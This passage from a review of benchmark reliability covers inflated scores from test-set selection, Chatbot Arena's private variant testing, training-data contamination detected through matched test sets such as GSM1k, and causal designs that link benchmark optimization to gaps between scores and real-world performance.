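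The experiment covered four combinations of model and task, with eight repetitions each, and its main hypotheses were fixed in advance. The final score was higher than accuracy on the held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Some of the improvement was real. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, the smaller model's held-out accuracy rose by 13.7 points when the loop used 16 questions for selection and by 24.2 when it used 256. On GSM8K, no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. A newer model that started from good instructions had little room to improve. With 16 selection questions, the loops' reported scores still rose by an average of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' queries, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77.

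Hu and Tang found the same problem in the internal scores of GEPA, a tool that improves prompts automatically. With 16 questions, those scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, they showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this doesn't call them into question.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve the results of whole runs, possibly because a version of the instructions that wins by luck has an inflated score, which later versions must beat even under the simple rule. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions at the end removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains the loops are meant to find, so measuring a gain of a few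 points takes several hundred questions.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Most of the difference comes from the number of questions. A model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 11.5 points on 16 questions, 2.9 on 256 and 0.9 on 2,500. Going from 16 questions to 256 should cut the inflation to about a quarter, roughly what Hu and Tang saw. Fregonara and colleagues split pools of 2,767 to 60,000 examples into training, validation and test sets, so their test scores were much less noisy. The pattern also holds within their study, where CIFAR-10 had the largest pool and RTE the smallest.

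The number of candidates explains much less. Fregonara and colleagues chose the best of 30 settings, and a full loop in Hu and Tang's experiment tried 80 rewrites. If the candidates are equally good, going from 30 to 80 raises the expected inflation from 2.0 to 2.4 standard errors. The loops were also adaptive, unlike random search, because each round built on the previous winner. Neither experiment isolates how much adaptivity added to the inflation.

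So the two results are compatible, and "choosing on the test set inflates scores" is too vague to be useful without the number of questions. Both experiments compare the winner's score with its performance on other questions of the same kind. This measures the noise (E) that selection picked up but not the benchmark-specific part (S), so a loop that shows no inflation on held-out questions might still have produced instructions that only help on that benchmark.

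### Keeping selection and reporting apart

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another. This wastes data, and the result depends on how the questions happen to be split. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method that repeats the split many times.

1. The developer finishes tuning and freezes a shortlist of prompts or programs.
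2. The evaluator takes a pool of questions that the developer didn't use for tuning and splits it in half at random.
3. Scores on one half determine how much weight each shortlisted prompt gets.
4. Scores on the other half, combined with those weights, give an estimate of performance.
5. The evaluator repeats this with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and averages the estimates.

A resampling procedure then gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the choice as well as from the grading.

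Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, with 11 open models, two tuning methods and four budgets. The winner's score on the questions used to choose it was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value. For one tuning method on the mathematics questions, the winner's score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

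This comparison favors SIREN, because the reference value is the long-run result of SIREN's own weighting rule. That rule also favors higher scorers only slightly. If two prompts score 40% and 30%, the setting used in the experiments gives them weights of about 52.5% and 47.5%, so the reported figure is close to the average of the two. A company that will deploy the 40% prompt wants to know how well that prompt will do, which is a different quantity. It could make the weighting favor the higher scorer more strongly, or pick only the top scorer in each split. But in a controlled test with nearly tied candidates, confidence intervals from picking only the top scorer contained the true value just 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for the gentler weighting.

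SIREN also starts only after tuning has ended, so its guarantees apply to the frozen shortlist and not to the search that produced it. It removes the inflation from picking a winner that scored well by luck, but it doesn't remove S, because all the questions in the pool come from the same benchmark.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

All these methods require knowing which candidates lost, and outsiders often don't have that information for public leaderboards. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

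*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many model variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they chose to release. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. These counts are estimates, because the private models were anonymous and the researchers identified them by asking each model who had made it. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

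One paper simulates a company that tests many variants and keeps the best, but its estimates of how much this raises the score are inconsistent. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

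They also submitted real models to the leaderboard. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

#### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated boost depends on a variance the researchers picked arbitrarily. The objection is right, because the boost is the standard deviation times the winner's curse multiplier. LMArena puts the real effect at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The response also notes that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. Each interval was about 20 points either way, so a difference of 17 points is ordinary luck. But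 a company that publishes the higher of two such scores still gains about 6 points on average.

The two sides disagree largely because they assume different things about the variants. If the variants are equally good, a boost of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had in mind variants that differ in quality, as the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B probably did, since their scores were 38 points apart, about twice the standard error of the difference. When variants differ that much, choosing the best of 27 could raise a score by much more than 11 points, and new votes wouldn't erase the gain.

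LMArena therefore argues that any sizable boost must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The first claim would follow if votes on the site measured only the target. But new votes from the same site are new items of the same kind. If voters reward long, cheerful answers more than customers do, a company that tests 27 variants will tend to release one that gives such answers, and it will keep its lead however many new votes are collected. Neither side compared the selected variants on an external measure, so we can't tell from their evidence how much of the boost was T and how much was S.

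They also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many variants as the site can handle. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and argue that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena's first response stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. The blogger Simon Willison thought this missed the main point, which was that companies could still test dozens of variants and publish only the best. The experiment by Fregonara and colleagues suggests that unequal access can affect rankings, since the order of their models held up when all had the same advantage but often changed when only one did.

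LMArena said it would mark a released model's score as provisional until the model collected another 2,000 votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The new votes would reduce the noise in the score. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would remove about 40% of the boost that the winning variant got from luck.

### The winner's curse among published scores

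Even if every company submitted just one model, the top score on a leaderboard would be too high on average, because it is selected for being the highest. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all the models on that sample and recorded how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full benchmark. Smaller samples are noisier, so they scaled the result down to estimate the effect at the full benchmark's size.

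The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks each. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. It would have been nearly 5 points if all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent. It was much smaller because most entries scored too low to have a realistic chance of ranking first, and the strong ones tend to solve the same tasks.

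A correction of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top SWE-bench Verified score in 2025. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group whose order the benchmark can't determine.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Both the correction and this test cover only luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. They say that contamination, adaptive submissions and selective reporting can add further bias. A company that tested 27 variants and published one counts as a single entry in their data, so the correction for its score is probably too small.

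### Linking a gap to selection

To establish a selection association, the level of evidence that links a symptom of divergence to repeated choice, researchers need to know how many candidates the developer tried, including unpublished ones, and how it chose among them. A developer that picks the top scorer on one benchmark selects more strongly for that benchmark's score than one that looks for a good compromise across twenty. A developer that studies the scores between attempts can also inflate them further than one that tests a fixed list.

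Readers can calculate how much of a gap luck could explain if they know the benchmark's standard error and how many variants the developer tried. Suppose the standard error is 1 point and the developer reports the best of 50 variants from a fixed list. Luck will then inflate the score by about 2.2 points on average, or less if the variants' errors are correlated. If the reported score is 10 points above the external measure, on a scale where the two should match, most of the gap must come from something else. The cause might be a benchmark-specific advantage that the selection favored, or one that all 50 variants had from the start.

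To distinguish these two possibilities, the external measure has to cover some of the losing variants as well as the winner. If the 49 losers also score about 10 points higher on the benchmark than on the external measure, picking the winner didn't create the gap. If the gap is much larger for the winner than for the typical loser, even after a retest on fresh items, selection probably favored something specific to the benchmark. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish the scores of all the variants a company tests, including the losers. Someone would still have to test the losers on an external measure, and companies seldom release them.

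## Do models do as well on questions they have not seen?

A model's score can also be too high because the model has already seen the questions. To check for this, researchers write new items as much like the old ones as possible, keep them private, and make sure the two sets are equally hard. They then give both sets to the same models, with the same prompt and grader, and compare the scores. (Other studies compare items published before and after a model's training data ends, which has problems of its own.)

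Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop from the old score to the new one into three parts. In plain terms:

old score − new score = familiarity + difficulty + luck

A model can score lower on new items than on old ones for several reasons. It may have an advantage on the old items because it trained on them or because its developers tuned it to them. The new items may be harder, even for a model that has seen neither set. The gap may also be due to chance in which items ended up in each set. Anyone who cites a drop as proof of contamination is assuming that the new items are no harder than the old ones.

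### A three-point difference in difficulty

Suppose a model scores 83% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones. Perhaps it saw 15% of the old questions in training, got all of those right, and solved 80% of the rest:

0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 80 = 83

The model may instead have seen none of the original questions, and the new ones may be three points harder. The two scores would be the same in either case. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error of the drop is 1.7 points, so the drop could also be due to chance. With 10,000 in each set, the standard error is about 0.5 points, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation but still doesn't show whether contamination or difficulty caused the drop.

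A model whose training data is older than both question sets can help show whether the first model's three-point drop comes from harder new questions or from familiarity with the old ones. If the older model also drops by three points, the new questions are probably harder. If it scores the same on both sets, the first model's drop may reflect familiarity with the old questions. The older model should be about as capable as the first, since the same change in difficulty can lower a weak model's score by many more points than a strong one's.

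Testing people who have seen neither set can also help check whether the two sets are equally hard. But questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models.

### New images for two old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image classification benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labeling instructions. The new test sets have 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

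Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The loss was equal to about five years of progress when an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses.

The better models, which were generally the later ones, lost less accuracy on the new images. Each point gained on the old images went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. This is evidence against explaining the drop by years of tuning on the same test images, because later models came after the most tuning and should have lost the most. The old scores overstated how well the models would do on the new images, but they ranked the models in almost the same order and did not exaggerate progress.

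Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were mainly harder. They offer a simple model of how this could produce the pattern, but don't claim it is the true explanation. In the model, each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. After some rescaling, accuracy is Φ(skill − average difficulty), where Φ is the area under the bell curve, as before. Making every image harder by the same amount subtracts a constant inside the brackets. The last column of this table applies that idea to some of their CIFAR-10 results.

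| Model | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Drop inside Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The largest drop in points is four times the smallest, but a single change in difficulty would explain nearly all of the drops. Someone who looked only at the points might conclude that the weakest of these four models had overfit the most.

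An experiment with ImageNet showed how easily a test set's difficulty can change. Recht and colleagues paid workers to pick out the images that belonged in each class, then built three test sets from the same pool of photographs. All the images were correctly labeled, and the sets differed only in how often workers had picked them. Compared with the original ImageNet, models averaged 2.1 points higher on the set with the most frequently picked images and 11.8 points lower on the set whose picking rate was closest to the original's.

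The closest match produced the largest drop, which is a little odd. One possible reason is that the ratings were noisy, because each came from as few as ten workers. If most of the photographs in the pool were less clear than ImageNet's, many of those with a good enough rating would have got it partly by luck. This is the winner's curse again, and it would make the new set harder than its ratings suggest.

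Recht and colleagues admit they can't rule out every kind of overfitting. If reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, the rankings would be unchanged and later models would still look better. They also had people classify CIFAR-10 images. On average, people did not do significantly worse on the new images that models found hardest, so human results alone would not have revealed the change in difficulty.

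### Kaggle's random splits

Splitting one pool of items at random largely removes the difficulty problem. Kaggle routinely does this in its competitions. Competitors submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which items count toward the public score and which toward the private one. They see only their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. Any systematic difference between the two scores should therefore come from tuning to the public items.

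Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, analyzed 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, average differences between public and private scores were mostly within two points and about as often negative as positive. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the differences were usually below one point, but still larger than chance would produce.

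Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. One had a split that wasn't really random. The others had very small test sets, in one case of 90 items, or data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these five as outliers, which is reasonable if the question is whether ordinary competitions are sound. But the theory predicts the most trouble with small test sets, so the reassuring result applies mainly to large ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 items.

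Bertran and colleagues, whose AI research agents appeared in the previous section, tested a possible explanation for why reusing test data does so little harm. They had a model summarize an agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), then gave a fresh agent only this summary and the training data. The fresh agent could largely reproduce the original result. Bertran and colleagues argue that a strategy this short can't contain much information about particular test items. When they encouraged agents to exploit the test data, fresh agents working from the summaries did not reproduce the extra gains.

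Kaggle competitors never saw the answers, however. Language models train on text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answer keys, so the evidence from Kaggle can't rule out that models memorized the answers.

### GSM1k, a copy of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the matched-test design to language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. At the data company Scale AI, they paid people to write new problems in the style of GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems described at the start. The writers saw three GSM8K examples at a time and had to produce a problem with a given number of steps, without using a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The final set, GSM1k, contains 1,205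 of the original 2,108 problems, after a last cut to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

They checked the match in several ways.

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets.

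These checks are limited evidence that the two sets are equally hard. The timed test had too few people to rule out that the new problems take up to about 10% longer to solve, and it measured speed more than accuracy. The largest version of GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either set, so its score could hardly have dropped even if the new problems were harder.

Comparing other models in the study provides a better check. Phi-2 scored 56.6% on GSM8K and Llama 2 70B scored 55.2%. On GSM1k, Phi-2's score fell by 6.3 points and Llama 2's by 0.8. Both models faced the same new problems, so a general difference in difficulty can't explain why only Phi-2 did much worse.

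#### Which models lost points

The largest drop was 8 points. Almost every size and version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. GPT-4o lost 0.2 points, and Claude 3 Opus gained 2.2, which fits with the new problems being slightly easier.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test using a second prompt, with a different answer format and worked examples from outside GSM8K. The overall pattern across model families was similar, but some individual results changed a lot.

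| Model | Drop with standard prompt | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Yi 6B Chat | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | −3.1 | 6.4 |

DeepSeekMath's score on GSM8K rose from 18.7% to 76.0% with the second prompt. With the first, it probably lost most of its points for badly formatted answers, which would hide any advantage from familiarity with the questions. Each of these drops has a standard error of one to two points, so a claim about a single model needs results from more than one prompt and is less safe than a claim about a whole model family.

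Leading models could have seen GSM8K in training and still show only small drops on new problems. GPT-4o solved 92.9% of the new problems. Memorizing half of GSM8K would have raised its GSM8K score by only about 3.5 points, because it could already solve most of those problems. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models probably learn to reason well enough to solve new problems even if some test questions are in their training data. They note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and doubt that the company carefully removed test questions from that model's data alone.

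Even the models with the largest drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2 got just over half of them right.

#### Signs of memorization

Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test set, adjusted for length, and compared it with the model's drop on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36. The abstract calls this figure r², but the analysis gives it as the correlation. The relationship is real but weak, with one ranking accounting for about 13% of the variation in the other.

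Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models are exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the test set a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned about GSM8K's solutions from a reward model, which graded its reasoning during training. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although they assigned the test set a high probability and their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. A model can therefore score lower on new questions without having memorized the old ones, and seeing some of the old ones may not raise its score much. Training on similar problems or choosing checkpoints by their GSM8K scores could also produce a drop.

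### Three ways to look for contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for test items. Developers commonly remove documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark. Outsiders usually can't search the data because companies rarely publish it. A search for exact wording also misses paraphrased items.

Outsiders can instead check whether a model assigns unusually high probabilities to the test questions, as Zhang and colleagues did. This method also works badly on paraphrases, and some text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it.

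*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) proposes a performance-based method for detecting contamination. It defines contamination as an inflated score that doesn't carry over to similar questions, whatever the cause. This is broader than the usual definition, which requires test items to be in the training data.

1. Choose a second test, such as reworded questions, new questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same task.
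2. Give both tests to about 20 reference models.
3. Fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the original benchmark from its score on the second test.
4. Compare the suspect model's actual score with the prediction, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling both the questions and the reference models.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the second test. Models with that score usually get 37% on the original, but this one gets 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The curve solves the problem in the CIFAR-10 table because it allows a difference in difficulty to change the scores of weak and strong models by different amounts.

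Dekoninck and colleagues compared detection methods on 61 models that they had deliberately trained on test questions or paraphrases of them. ConStat detected 98% of the models whose scores didn't carry over to new questions. The best method based on probabilities detected 71%, but it needed clean test items, which an outsider wouldn't have, to set its threshold. The one competing method that worked without such items detected 16%. These rates cover only contaminated models, so they don't show how often each method would wrongly flag a clean one.

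| Method | What it can miss | When it can suggest inflation that isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Paraphrases, and any model with secret training data | The model saw the items but gained nothing |
| Model probabilities | Rephrased items | The text is easy to predict anyway |
| Performance (ConStat) | Inflation that the reference models share | The two tests need different formats or skills |

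Phi-2's GSM8K score looked inflated by 39 points when compared with its score on MathQA, a different math benchmark. But GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while the version of MathQA that Dekoninck and colleagues used required it to choose an option immediately. They suspect that this difference explains much of the gap, and they advise caution when using a different benchmark to check for inflation.

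The methods can also give different estimates of how much a score is inflated. ConStat used new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo and estimated that Mistral 7B's GSM8K score was inflated by 8.3 points. The same model scored only 2.7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Both estimates are imprecise enough that the true figure could be about 5 or 6 points.

### Models that recite the test

All the models discussed so far date from 2024 or earlier. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested newer ones in November 2026. Their main test needs no matched questions and uses base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants.

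The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the right answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer, and none of it had been in the prompt. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases.

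ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's coding problems along with their reference solutions, 80.1% of the math test GSM8K and 34.6% of the science test GPQA. It copied a typo, "examble", from one problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and none of GPQA.

All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but Qin and colleagues don't count this as evidence of exposure. The benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other without having seen it in training.

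#### What happens without credit for leaked items

Qin and colleagues then rescored each model on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong but keeping it in the total. The last column shows the result when an item counts as leaked even if the model reproduces only the question, without the options or answer.

| Model | Original average | No credit for leaked items | No credit, looser rule |
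|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |

Marking all the leaked questions wrong lowers ERNIE's score by 16.6 points and moves it from first place to last. The reduced score is a lower bound on what ERNIE would have scored if those questions had been new to it. It might have solved many of them anyway, so the leak may have inflated its score by less than 16.6 points.

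A comparison of ERNIE's leaked questions with the rest suggests that the true figure could be much higher. The last two columns follow from the published scores and leak rates.

| Benchmark | Original score | No credit for leaked items | Right on leaked items | Right on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

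If ERNIE had not seen GSM8K's leaked questions and had done as well on them as on the others, it would have scored about 86%, which would put the inflation at about 5 points, not 74. The same assumption gives about 9 points for GPQA and 1 for OpenBookQA. These figures are rough because the leaked questions may have been easier or harder than the others, and ERNIE may have memorized some of the others without reciting them.

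Undetected leaks also weaken the lower bound. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, with stricter tests and somewhat different reference solutions. ERNIE could reproduce the text of 98.8% of these problems, but only 6.1% counted as leaked under the strict rule, so it kept nearly all its credit for them. In the other direction, the WinoGrande matches lower every model's average by about half a point, around a third of the total loss for DeepSeek and Hy3.

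The new ranking is therefore no more trustworthy than the old one. On MATH-500, where the strict rule found no leaks for any of the four models, ERNIE had the highest score. The study is strong evidence that test items got into the training data, but weaker evidence about how much this raised the scores.

#### Signs in finished models

Qin and colleagues also repeated two earlier tests on fully trained models. One was MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers interpret these drops as a sign of overfitting, but the modified tasks may also be harder. Without a model unfamiliar with the original tasks, the results cannot show how much each factor contributed.

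The other test checked whether a model's output included rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify the singers' ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its output included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. When it solved tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, and a good guess could look like recall, but the comparison with the older model makes this better evidence of exposure than the drop on MaxxBench.

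### From new questions to real use

If a model does worse on well-matched new items, its score on the old items was inflated. If it scores six points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, the GSM8K score overstated its ability to solve problems of that kind by about six points. The drop doesn't show how well the model would help a pupil with homework, because GSM1k also consists of tidy word problems with a single number as the answer. In terms of B = T + S + E, the drop measures only the part of S that is tied to the old items, because any advantage that works on all questions in the same style raises both scores equally.

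A model can therefore pass a matched test without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The text-only model, for example, beat radiologists on held-out questions about X-rays without access to the images.

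## When can observational data show that optimizing for a benchmark caused the gap?

Claiming that optimizing for a benchmark caused the gap between a model's score and its real-world performance means comparing the model with a counterfactual, the version that would exist if its developer had ignored the benchmark. Outsiders can't retrain commercial models to create that version, so they have to rely on what developers have already done and chosen to publish.

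### Optimizing compared with what?

For any one model, with the benchmark score B and the external measure M on the same scale,

effect on the gap = (B with optimization − B without) − (M with optimization − M without)

"Without" is ambiguous, because the developer would have done something else with the time and money. In the earlier example, optimizing raised B by 6 points and M by 4, so its effect on the gap was 2 points compared with doing nothing. But if the developer would otherwise have paid for general training that raised B by 3 and M by 5, the effect is (6 − 3) − (4 − 5) = 4 points. Optimizing also left real-world performance one point lower than general training would have. Anyone making the causal claim should therefore say what they think the developer would have done instead.

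### Why comparing developers isn't enough

Benchmark pressure, meaning how hard a developer works to raise a particular score, is only one of several connected causes.

- A developer's resources affect its base model, its training data and how much benchmark pressure it can apply.
- The base model and training data affect both the score and the target.
- Benchmark pressure affects the score directly, as when a developer picks checkpoints by their scores, and also through the training data, as when it buys problems like the benchmark's.
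- Practice on those problems may improve the target too.
- The score affects later pressure, since developers tend to work hardest where they are behind.

An analyst should compare developers with similar resources and base models, but should not adjust for all differences in training data. Training on benchmark-like problems is one way of optimizing for the benchmark, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect.

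Confounding can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Labs that optimize heavily for a benchmark are often rich and have large models, and the strongest models in the GSM1k study lost almost nothing on new questions. If optimization adds five points to the gap and a better base model removes five, heavy and light optimizers will have the same gap. Model size is an especially difficult confounder because it affects nearly every score. When Kearns analyzed results from many benchmarks with the methods psychologists use to identify human abilities, the dominant "ability" appeared to be a proxy for model size.

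Selective publication can produce a gap without any optimization. Suppose a company runs ten benchmarks, and each score differs from the model's real ability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the company publishes the four most flattering scores, they will be about 3.6 points too high on average, even if it didn't train the model for any of the benchmarks.

Sometimes the gap causes the optimizing, which is called reverse causation. A company whose coding model is popular with programmers but does badly on a famous benchmark has a good reason to start training for it. Someone who later compares companies may find that the ones that optimize most have unusually small gaps, and wrongly conclude that optimizing brings scores closer to real-world performance.

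### A table of ten models

Public scores alone are weak evidence that developers have optimized for capability benchmarks and neglected safety, as the audit by Ulurmak and Kurban illustrates. They collected scores for ten models and put them on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability ranged from 0.86 to 0.92, while robustness, which here means resisting up to 100 attempts to make the model break its safety rules, ranged from 0.15 to 0.52.

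Ulurmak and Kurban's figures can't show that optimizing for a benchmark caused the gap, because they come from different test protocols, and putting them on one scale doesn't make them comparable. Ulurmak and Kurban also estimated 13 of the 70 basic figures instead of taking them from published results. In their table of scores, they mark only one of the ten robustness figures as an estimate, but in their table of sources, they label eight of the ten "estimated". They say the two labels mean different things, so it is unclear how many of the figures anyone measured directly.

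Robustness also isn't an external measure of capability, since a model can be excellent at mathematics yet easy to trick. The published figures give a correlation between the two of about 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.75. Ulurmak and Kurban present the table as an illustration and call the association indeterminate.

### Designs that can do better

Some observational designs come closer to an experiment by using a comparison in place of the missing counterfactual. Each depends on an assumption about that comparison.

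| Design | What researchers compare | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | Problems published before and after a model's training data ends | The problems don't change in other ways, and the model saw few of the later ones |
| Difference-in-differences | The change in the gap for developers that started optimizing and for those that didn't | The gaps would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
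| Dose-response | Models or items with more and less exposure | Nothing else that affects the result rises with exposure |
| Unaffected comparison test | Gains on the benchmark and on a test that nobody optimizes for | The two tests would otherwise show the same gains |
| One base model | Versions with the same early training and different later training | The versions differ in nothing else that affects the gap |

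### Codeforces problems before and after September 2021

In March 2023, Horace He tweeted that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest pre-2021 problems on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and none out of ten recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) followed up on this observation with a natural experiment, in which an outside event, rather than a researcher, creates the groups being compared. The event was the September 2021 training cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

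They combined the cutoff with a dose-response design. For each problem, they counted how often its name or ID appeared on GitHub and recorded the share of test cases each model's solution passed. The table shows the odds ratio for a one-unit increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count, adjusted for problem difficulty. A ratio of 1 means no association.

| Model | 6,738 problems before the cutoff | 1,378 problems after the cutoff |
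|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

If GPT-4 would pass 30% of a problem's test cases, an odds ratio of 1.045 raises that to about 31%. If the logarithms are natural, an increase from one GitHub mention to 100 would raise the 30% to about 34%.

GPT-4 did better on widely copied problems from before its training cutoff, but not on those from after it. If widely copied problems were easier in ways that the difficulty rating misses, GPT-4 should have done better on them in both periods. This makes the study much stronger than a plain comparison of old and new problems.

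The result is less clear for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Roberts and colleagues describe the change at the cutoff as significant for both models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's two ratios are only about 1.3 standard errors apart, based on a rough calculation from the published intervals. Those intervals may also be too narrow, because Roberts and colleagues count each test case as a separate trial even though one bug can make a program fail many of them.

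The study also covered Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles. Among puzzles released before the cutoff, the models did better on those with a greater presence on GitHub. Neither model solved any of the later puzzles, so no such association could have appeared after the cutoff, and its absence is uninformative.

A problem's presence on GitHub made no difference to how well the models recalled its title. This fits poorly with the contamination explanation, because if the models had learned these problems from copies on GitHub, they should be better at recalling the titles of problems that were copied more often.

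#### Was the cutoff a clean break?

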